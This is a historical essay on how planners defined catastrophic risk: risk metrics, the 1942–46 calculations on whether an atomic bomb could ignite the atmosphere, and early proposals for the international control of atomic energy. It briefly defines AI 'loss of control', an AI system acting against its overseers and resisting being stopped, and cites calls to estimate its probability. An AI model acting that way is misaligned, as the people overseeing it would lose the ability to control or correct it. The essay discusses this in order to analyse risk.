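# How national security planners have defined catastrophic risk, from the atomic bomb to advanced AI

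## How a planner defines a catastrophe: damage, likelihood and thresholds

National security planners use "catastrophic risk" to mean the chance of harm beyond a level that a government or institution treats as different in kind from ordinary loss. A factory fire or a lost battle falls below that level, while a nuclear war exceeds it by almost any measure. Since 1942 planners have argued over what else exceeds it, such as an engineered epidemic, a terrorist with a stolen bomb, or an AI system that gives a terrorist expert help. Governments have used this threshold to choose which weapons to ban and which accidents to design against.

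National security planners work in several kinds of organisation. Defence ministries write the war plans. National security councils, the small bodies that advise a president or prime minister, rank the dangers. Weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs, calculate what a device will do. Governments also pay outsiders for analysis, the best known being RAND, a non-profit research organisation that grew out of work for the US air forces. Homeland security agencies are newer: Congress created the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002. The range of officials involved has continued to grow. For an assessment of global catastrophic risk that Congress ordered in 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lists officials from the president's national security adviser to the heads of NASA and the Treasury.

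### The weapons and their vocabulary

A transformative military technology changes how much an attack can destroy, or who can carry one out. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. A fission bomb, the type the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms in a very fast chain reaction. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to force nuclei of heavy hydrogen together, which releases far more energy. Engineers express that energy as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, and the largest American test, in 1954, released about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much.

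Fallout is radioactive dust that falls after a nuclear explosion, often far downwind. It is heaviest when the bomb bursts close enough to the ground to draw up soil. A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever weapons survived. Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by convincing the enemy that the harm from retaliation would outweigh the gains from attacking.

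Biological weapons use pathogens or toxins. A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so an attack can harm far more people than it first infects. A toxin is a poison that a living thing makes, such as botulinum toxin, and it cannot multiply. Planners often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the initials CBRN.

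The AI vocabulary is newer and less settled. A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, usually one trained with very large amounts of computing power. Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their chance without it. Loss of control, which does not require a human attacker, means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it.

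### Risk as likelihood and consequence

Most official definitions of risk combine likelihood and consequences. The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, "as determined by its likelihood and the associated consequences". The same wording appears in *Risk Basis*, a training page from the federal disaster agency, FEMA, and among the definitions in *Risk*, a glossary entry from the Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories.

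The quickest way to combine damage and likelihood is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 500 deaths then counts as five expected deaths, the average over many repetitions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They proposed defining risk as a list of everything that could go wrong, with the probability and damage of each event. Sorting the list by damage yields a curve that gives the chance of losing at least any given amount.

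Two dangers can differ in damage and likelihood but have the same expected deaths. Suppose industrial accidents in a country kill exactly 100 people every year, while a germ laboratory there has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an escape that kills a million people. The laboratory's expected deaths are a million divided by 10,000, or 100 a year, the same as for the accidents.

| | Industrial accidents | Laboratory escape |
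|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least 100 deaths in a given year | certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a given year | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of no deaths at all in fifty years | none | about 99.5% |

Few planners would treat these alike. The accidents leave hospitals and government working, and inspectors learn something from each year's deaths about the next year's. The escape could overwhelm the people responsible for responding to it. The figure of a million also covers only the direct toll, and DHS notes that indirect effects, such as economic disruption, may be greater and longer-lasting. Nobody has records from which to estimate the probability of an escape. If the true odds are one in 1,000, expected deaths are 1,000 a year and the two expected tolls are not equal. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues more generally in *Quantitative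 Risk Analysis* that the average may be enough for someone who cares about average losses, but not for a risk-averse decision maker, who puts more weight on the extremes.

Multiplying likelihood by damage is still useful because it makes an official compare dangers on one scale, and people sometimes depart from it for poor reasons. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for DHS (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviews research in which people rate the hazards they dread as riskier. It also cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that each further increase in a death toll moves people less. Planners may therefore overreact to a danger they dread and still fail to grasp its size. The last line of the table also shows a career incentive, since an official who ignores the laboratory for fifty years will almost certainly appear to have been right. Paté-Cornell accepts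 that someone may decide to ignore a rare but grave event, but argues that they should at least do so explicitly.

Planners can use past events to estimate the likelihood of natural hazards. Willis and colleagues report that an asteroid about 30 metres across, enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly every 100 years, and one of about 3,000 metres, enough for global devastation, roughly every 10 million years. Geological and astronomical evidence supports those figures. For nuclear war in this century, they found estimates ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent. DHS explains part of the gap by separating two meanings of probability. If probability means long-run frequency, nobody can precisely estimate the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack, because there have been too few. If it means degree of belief, experts can always give a number, but that number reflects their knowledge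 rather than a measured frequency.

For deliberate attacks, DHS multiplies the chance that somebody tries by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In its example, there is a 5 per cent chance of an attempt, a 10 per cent chance that staff fail to stop it and a 30 per cent chance that security equipment fails as well, which gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 per cent. These probabilities are hard to estimate because attackers react to defences. Unlike a flood, a terrorist may well respond to a guard by moving on to the unguarded building next door. DHS also warns that where human choice is involved, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. An attacker may pick a target because the damage would be great, whereas deterrence is supposed to make war less likely by making retaliation more terrible. In both cases, a planner cannot estimate likelihood and damage separately and then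 combine them.

### Five ways of defining a catastrophe

Since good probabilities are so scarce, planners have often preferred definitions that need fewer of them. Five forms recur.

The simplest definition goes by class of weapon, so certain weapons count whatever damage they do. A shell full of nerve gas counts even if it lands in an empty field. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction largely in this way, as "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", together with future weapons of comparable destructive effect (quoted in UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*, 1990). A list is easy to apply because an inspector only needs to identify the weapon. But it leaves out an air raid that burns down a city with ordinary incendiaries.

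Time's *Armaments* reported another proposal before the same commission, in which Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, wanted the term to cover any invention that could kill and destroy as much as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". That comes close to a consequence threshold, which is a level of deaths or damage above which an event counts as catastrophic. Willis and colleagues cite a modern threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster-reduction office. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 meets this threshold. On the figures alone, so does cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year. Willis and colleagues infer that the definition is meant for sudden, novel events, and they object that it leaves out slow harm and the breakdown of governments. A threshold can also serve as a target,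 as it did in assured destruction, the American standard of the 1960s for how much of the Soviet Union a second strike had to be able to destroy.

A likelihood threshold is a probability above which a danger is unacceptable. For example, a regulator might license a dam only if engineers can show that its yearly chance of collapse is below one in 100,000. Someone must first decide that collapse is the harm to worry about, so a likelihood threshold always depends on a judgement about consequences. Engineers can't observe a dam for long enough to measure such a small probability, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts, and the result is only as good as their understanding of how dams fail.

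Emergency agencies tend to work from a planning scenario, a specified attack or disaster that they must prepare for whatever its probability. A government might tell every large city to plan for a ten-kiloton nuclear bomb in its centre, and a mayor can then count burn beds without knowing how likely the attack is. But the choice of scenario determines what the city prepares for, as an estimate of probability otherwise would. Often no one defends that choice, and a city can prepare thoroughly for the wrong event.

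The fifth form is a capability threshold, an ability of a weapon, a group or an AI model that triggers safeguards before any harm occurs. An AI company might decide, for instance, to require stronger protections before releasing any model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Testers can check for an ability, at least roughly, even when they can't estimate the odds of an attack. But the ability matters only because of assumptions about how many people an attack might kill and how many attackers would try, and whoever sets the threshold may not state those assumptions.

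### Five questions

Anyone writing a definition in any of these forms has to settle, explicitly or by default, what harm counts, how much of it, how likely it may be, who decides, and what to leave out.

Planners have usually measured harm in deaths, but they have also counted factories, territory and the survival of a government. Willis and colleagues assess damage to ecosystems and to the stability of societies as well as deaths. The choice of measure can change which danger ranks as worst, since an attack that wrecks a power grid may kill few people on the first day.

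Some planners use a number to define how much damage counts as catastrophic, and others use a description. The 2022 American statute, as codified in the U.S. Code, covers events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" and gives no number. A description leaves room for judgement in cases that nobody foresaw, but it also lets people argue afterwards that the threshold lay elsewhere. Planners express likelihood in different ways too. DHS accepts words such as "rare", frequencies and strict probabilities, and two officials who agree that an event is "unlikely" may have very different odds in mind.

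Who decides whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on office and partly on knowledge. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to keep the decision maker's preferences out of their estimates, so that the attitude to risk enters only when the decision is made. That leaves open whose attitude it should be. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. In national security, the people who know about a danger often work in secret, and they may accept a risk on behalf of a public that has never heard of it.

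Kaplan and Garrick addressed what a definition omits when they answered a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants. The critic worried about accidents the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a line marked "other" to every list, with its own probability. They argued that the absence of any such accident so far is always available as evidence for that probability. They added that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted dangers. Their reply is fair for reactors, where operating experience builds up each year, but weaker for the dangers that occupy security planners. Planners would learn very little from fifty years without a disaster at the invented laboratory, with its odds of one in 10,000, and a weapon that nobody has tested yet has no such record.

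## 1942 to 1946: calculating whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb was exploded, a few of the physicists working on it asked whether the explosion might spread through the air or the sea and end life on Earth. This would clearly be a catastrophe, with no need for a threshold to define one, but they had to find out whether it could happen. Physicists were still arguing in public in the 1970s about how to describe the answer.

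### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a history of early fusion research, lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb. The year before, Enrico Fermi had suggested that a fission explosion could ignite fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another because they are all positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which in a gas requires a very high temperature.

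In a 1991 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller then came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse to form carbon and oxygen, releasing energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the reaction would sustain itself and spread. The theorists believed at the time that a bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, so it was natural to ask what else it might ignite.

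Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Philip Ball writes in Nautilus that the two men talked beside a lake in Michigan, where Compton was on holiday. In Compton's later account, Oppenheimer feared that a bomb could ignite the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. Ball dates the conversation to July 1943, but 1942 fits the other evidence better. Bethe placed it in 1942, Oppenheimer wrote his summary of the Berkeley meeting on 20 August of that year, and the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, also dates Teller's idea to 1942.

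Meanwhile, Bethe estimated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to penetrate each other and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He said that Teller soon agreed, and that Oppenheimer did too when he returned from seeing Compton. Compton never saw the calculation, which may explain why he remembered the danger so differently.

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who worked through it in much more detail. The two apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but its contents are not generally known. Bethe maintained that the matter was settled before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, on 16 July 1945. Fermi jokingly took bets that morning on whether the test would set fire to the atmosphere. According to Carr, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people down. When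 the flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior science administrator, expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The fullest surviving argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, and remained classified until 1973. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) quotes the report's closing caution as a warning that the project's leaders had before they went ahead with Trinity, but they could not have read the report by then.

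A letter Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 better supports Häggström's broader point that some uncertainty remained that July. Teller thought the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air, so he had a reason to emphasize the contrast. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain at Trinity that the air would not ignite, and had worried only about whether a component he had helped to design would work.

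Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared two rates. A region of very hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation. If it gains faster than it loses, it grows hotter and the reaction can spread. If it loses faster than it gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) calculates the ratio of the energy the heated air would lose to the energy it would gain from fusion. Ignition requires a ratio below 1. The paper finds the gains by multiplying the density of nitrogen by the rate at which nuclei at a given temperature would collide and react, and then by the energy of each reaction. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass energy to electrons that have come loose from their atoms at such temperatures. The electrons give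 off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to that radiation. A region large enough to trap the radiation would not help the reaction, because filling it with radiation at the required temperature would take far more energy than the fusion could supply.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure.

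| Uncertain point | What they assumed | Why this overstated the danger |
|---|---|---|
| How often colliding nitrogen nuclei react | A target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which treats every direct hit as a reaction | Many hits would not lead to fusion, and later measurements put the area at about one barn or less |
| Energy from each reaction | 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) every time | Most of the possible reactions yield less usable energy |
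| Where the energy goes | It stays where it is released and heats the nuclei first | Fast particles would carry some of it away, and cooler electrons radiate less |

They also considered other reactions that might release energy. A bomb exploded over the ocean could raise clouds of steam and so add hydrogen to the air, but they found that hydrogen reacting with nitrogen would not add significantly to the energy gains they had already deliberately overestimated. The particles produced by one fusion might also strike other nitrogen nuclei and react again. For neutrons and helium nuclei, the measured effective target areas for these reactions were about an eighth of a barn even at their peaks.

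At lower temperatures the air would lose far more energy than it gained. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter, which the three called the "only disquieting feature" of their result. The safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, reached its lowest value of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than a hundred billion degrees. Gains are proportional to the target area of the nitrogen nucleus, so if the true area were one barn, the gains would halve and the factor would be about 3.2.

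To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. A helium nucleus from the fusion of nitrogen travels about 57 metres through air before it gives up its energy, so a smaller hot region would lose energy through its edges. Heating a sphere of that radius to a temperature of 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity device. The million-kilogram figure assumes that all the energy would go into the air, but the physicists thought at most 1 per cent of it would.

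They considered larger bombs anyway, including one that burned deuterium, which might be more dangerous because less of its energy would leave as radiation. But in a large hot region, light on its way out tends to collide with fast electrons and, on average, gains energy from them, through a form of Compton scattering. This second kind of energy loss grows with the size of the region, so a bomb big enough to heat the necessary volume would also create the conditions that stop the reaction. With this loss included, the three judged a chain reaction in air impossible.

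They were more guarded on their last page, where they acknowledged that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, they wrote, might cause earth shock and radioactive contamination on a catastrophic, worldwide scale. The energy balance did not address that second danger, because it tested only whether the burning would spread. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to propagate, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

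### Three in a million

None of these calculations produced a probability. The figure people usually cite comes from "The bomb – the end of the world?", a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would not have gone on with the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth at more than about three in a million. By her account, the result was slightly lower, and the project continued. He also told her it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

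Later accounts give different numbers. Horgan gives one in three million, which is about nine times stricter than Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on supervising powerful AI systems, gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, which is ten times looser than Buck's. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it with his students, and they call the story apocryphal.

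If Buck reported him correctly, Compton set a likelihood threshold of three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths. By Compton's account, one administrator accepted that risk for everyone. In Buck's report the threshold applied to the whole project, though later retellings often attach it to the Trinity test.

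There are reasons to doubt her. Ball points out that many of Compton's remarks in her article repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. He gave his fullest reply in 1976, after the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe wrote that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

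The two accounts are more compatible than Bethe's tone suggests. Oppenheimer reached Compton before hearing Bethe's answer, so Compton could well have said in 1942 what odds he would tolerate, and he may never have learned that the theorists no longer needed a limit. Buck's claim that a calculation came out just under that limit is much harder to believe. Bethe's estimate dealt with whether nuclei could react, and the 1946 report deals with energy, so neither could have produced a probability "slightly less" than three in a million.

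The planners of the Trinity test set numerical limits for radiation exposure. According to Carr, three doctors met at the base camp on 14 July 1945, two days before the test, and capped the dose at 75 roentgens over two weeks. Carr also gives the dose rate at which they would evacuate nearby towns. The only limit for ignition of the atmosphere comes from Buck's article, published fourteen years after the test. Formal standards for the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion began in 1957.

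In Bethe's and Compton's accounts the question stayed among physicists, but in Germany it reached Hitler. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Ball doubts that this concern influenced the German programme, whose physicists did not expect to finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

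Percy Bridgman, an American Nobel laureate in physics, objected to treating any level of this risk as tolerable. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test in the Pacific, he wrote to Bethe that any case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" would seem very weak to an outsider. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument had been flimsy.

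### A proof with a margin

Bethe objected to Buck's use of a probability. Probabilities suit events that may or may not happen, such as a valve failing, but air that loses 1.6 units of energy for each unit it gains will cool every time. The factor of 1.6 therefore can't be converted into odds. For the conclusion to be wrong, the actual gains would have to be more than 60 per cent above the physicists' deliberately inflated estimate, or the losses correspondingly below their estimate.

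The proof itself could be mistaken, so the chance of ignition is still a question of probability. Suppose a reviewer believes that one in 1,000 arguments as complicated as this one contains a serious mistake. The chance of ignition would be much smaller than one in 1,000, because a faulty argument can still reach a true conclusion. But to defend a figure as low as three in a million, the reviewer would have to judge that only about three in 1,000 such mistakes hide a real danger, and the energy balance gives no basis for that judgement. The three physicists' caution about less simple modes of burning reflects this kind of doubt, and resembles the line marked "other" that Kaplan and Garrick wanted on every list of accidents.

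Further physics research can reduce this kind of doubt. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California calculated what it would take for a nuclear detonation to spread through an atmosphere or an ocean. They found that neither Earth's air nor its sea could sustain the reaction under any circumstances. The sea would need about twenty times as much deuterium as it has, and then a bomb of 20 million megatons, more than a million times the yield of the largest American test. Their result supports Bethe's word "impossible" better than the 1946 evidence did, which relied on a factor of 1.6 and an unmeasured cross-section.

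In 2025 Tegmark called on companies building superintelligent AI to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of it, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The objection is that AI has no equivalent of the known laws of radiation and nuclear collision that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could work from. Häggström holds that there are no reliable estimates of the probability that releasing a new model leads to catastrophe.

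## 1945 to 1950: international control, the UN definition of mass destruction and the hydrogen bomb

The ignition calculations concerned a single explosion. Even before the Trinity test, other scientists on the project worried about what would happen once several countries had atomic bombs and feared one another. That danger depended on decisions governments had yet to make, so an energy calculation could not settle the question. Over the next five years, scientists, diplomats and officials defined the danger in several incompatible ways, and their proposed remedies usually followed from their definitions.

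### The Franck Report and Stimson's proposals

In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a paper for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that historians call *The "Franck Report"* (1945). Its members included the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physicist Leo Szilard, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. The committee wrote that its members lived with a vision of "a Pearl Harbor disaster repeated in thousand-fold magnification" in every major American city.

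The committee considered two ways the United States might protect itself alone and expected both to fail. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Building more bombs than anyone else would fail because a country that feared being outgunned might strike first, and could hide bombs in American cities in advance. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had taken the opposite view two months earlier, arguing that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead.

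Franck's committee estimated that one bomb could destroy about three square miles of a city, and that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy more than ten. A country with ten tons of atomic explosives might then devastate 500 square miles or more. An attacker could use that capacity to destroy a hundred American districts of five square miles each, chosen so that their loss would cripple the country's ability to defend itself. The committee measured catastrophe by the share of a nation's people and industry that one attack could destroy. If Americans scattered their factories and cities until no 500 square miles mattered that much, an attack would not be worthwhile. The committee admitted that this would mean "staggering difficulties", and raised it mainly to show what the country would face without an international agreement.

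The Franck Report urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan, and then to seek international control. One method it proposed was to ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could extract enough material for a bomb, although this would also rule out nuclear power. It estimated that without an agreement, other countries would overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

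In July 1945, Stimson advised President Truman to go slowly on sharing anything with the Soviet Union until its government put its promised constitution into effect. By September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb to force such a change, and he wanted to approach Moscow directly after talks with Britain. His deputy, Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, supported an agreement to limit the bomb's use in war and encourage peaceful uses. Stimson hoped that approaching Moscow would build trust, and he proposed no detailed system for verifying compliance.

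### Defining danger by activity

In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study a system for international control of atomic energy. The committee brought in five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

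The consultants first asked whether it would be enough for countries to promise not to build bombs and to admit inspectors. They decided unanimously that it would not, because peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for weapons, so an inspector would have to establish what its operators meant to do with the plutonium. The consultants also cited an estimate that guarding one uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank.

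They therefore defined danger by activity, counting an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could solve after subtle alterations, one of three problems: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning either into a weapon. Uranium-235 is the scarce form of uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. The dangerous activities were mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235), making and extracting plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.

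An international Atomic Development Authority, which some writers since 2023 have taken as a model for governing AI, would own and run all of these. A government that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules even if it wanted the metal for medical research, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." This rule set a capability threshold, and a violation would give warning years before anyone had a bomb. The rule also made inspection easier, because inspectors could recognise a forbidden mine without knowing the owner's plans.

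National governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a small number of weapons. Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme, and the consultants conceded that new methods might defeat it. The idea has lasted for uranium, and regulators still treat low-enriched uranium as much safer than highly enriched uranium. It gave far less protection for plutonium than the consultants hoped, because weapon designers can use plutonium with an unfavourable mix of isotopes.

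The consultants could draw these boundaries because uranium was indispensable. They thought nobody would be able to sustain fusion reactions like the sun's on Earth in the foreseeable future. Their scheme would still have covered the hydrogen bomb, which needs a fission bomb to ignite it. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would be the first to notice when it did.

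The Acheson-Lilienthal report also planned for the failure of international control. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alert its rivals without gaining much of a lead over them. Unlike Compton in Pearl Buck's account, the report set no limit on the acceptable probability of disaster. It admitted that some risk of illicit work would remain, and raised the question of whether that risk was so large that leaving every nation to arm itself would be better.

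### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and the distinction between dangerous and safe activities, but added penalties, agreed in advance, for such acts as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be little time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

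TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates thought the veto clause "unrealistic". The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before controls, while the United States wanted controls first. When the commission voted on 31 December 1946, the Soviet delegate abstained, objecting that the American plan did not ban the bomb itself. *The Manhattan Project* dates the plan's effective end to early 1947. In 1948 the Soviet government again proposed a complete ban on atomic weapons, calling them weapons of aggression and not of defence, according to a United Nations record. An international body would have supervised the ban within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

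Baruch's veto clause made the negotiation harder, but it probably was not why the plan failed. Documents in the collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, were not convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The original Acheson-Lilienthal proposals already required Moscow to let foreigners survey its territory and run its uranium mines. The veto also mattered less than Baruch supposed, because a government prepared to seize a plant and risk war was unlikely to be stopped by a vote. Spreading the plants among countries would have given some protection without a vote. Some American scientists still thought the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals sound in November 1949, when the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed a paper from members at Brookhaven, a laboratory near New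 York.

### The UN definition, clause by clause

In a January 1946 resolution, the UN General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but did not define the phrase. A separate Commission for Conventional Armaments dealt with ordinary forces, so it needed to know where its responsibility ended. In August 1948 it adopted a four-part definition, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reproduces.

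| Clause | What it covers | What it leaves out or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| "atomic explosive weapons" | Every nuclear bomb or shell, however small | Reactors, mines and other steps towards a bomb |
| "radioactive material weapons" | Devices that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion | An ordinary bomb that breaks open a reactor |
| "lethal chemical and biological weapons" | Nerve gas, anthrax | Tear gas, agents that only incapacitate, and perhaps diseases of crops |
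| "any weapons developed in the future" with comparable destructive effect | New weapons on the scale of those listed | Weapons that already existed in 1948 |

The last clause adds a threshold based on effects to what is otherwise a list of weapons. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) still cited it as evidence that diplomats had foreseen new kinds of weapon. But the threshold is unclear, because a new weapon qualifies if its effects are comparable to those of "the atomic bomb or other weapons mentioned above", which include a single shell of poison gas. Read literally, the clause might include any large new conventional bomb, which the commission can hardly have wanted. If the atomic bomb is the only serious standard, a new weapon would have to destroy something like the centre of a city.

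The clause also compares individual weapons rather than whole attacks. In March 1945 American bombers burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo, several times the area that Franck's committee expected one atomic bomb to destroy. The definition excludes such a raid because incendiaries were not new and because the damage came from hundreds of aircraft. A computer attack that cut off a country's electricity for months might kill thousands as water supplies and hospitals failed, but it would count only if officials included indirect deaths in a weapon's "destructive effect". The definition would cover plague used as a weapon but not a machine that taught its user to breed it. The UN commission defined only finished weapons, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had proposed controlling the means of making them.

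### How many bombs would poison the air

The definition treated each weapon separately, but by 1948 scientists had begun to ask what many bombs would do together. Frederick Reines, a physicist at Los Alamos, estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947) how many explosions would expose everyone on Earth to a given dose of radiation. He used the Nagasaki bomb as his unit and took about 500 roentgens as a lethal dose. He calculated the gamma radiation that would reach the ground if fission products, the radioactive fragments of split nuclei, mixed evenly through various layers of the air. He also considered a separate case in which they all settled evenly on the Earth's surface.

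Reines estimated that it would take several hundred thousand Nagasaki bombs to produce a lethal dose everywhere if the radioactive material lay on the Earth's surface. If the material stayed high in the air, the atmosphere would absorb most of the radiation and far more bombs would be needed. He remarked that using so many would amount to killing the world's population by allotting bombs to individuals. He considered his estimate accurate only to within a factor of 20, and warned that real weather would leave some regions much more contaminated than others.

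The answer depended heavily on the harm he chose. Reines also calculated how many bombs would expose people to 0.1 roentgen a day, the accepted daily limit at the time, and how many would match the dose from natural cosmic rays. He doubted that even the cosmic-ray dose was harmless, since cosmic rays cause mutations in fruit flies. He counted only radiation from outside the body and left out smoke, which scientists did not connect with nuclear winter until decades later.

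That last omission became important in 1949, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the American bomb programme, began a secret fallout study called Project Gabriel. Its scientists came to regard strontium-90, a fission product, as the main long-term hazard. It settles on soil and crops, enters food and lodges in bone because it is chemically similar to calcium. It can therefore give people a harmful dose even where the gamma radiation outdoors is weak.

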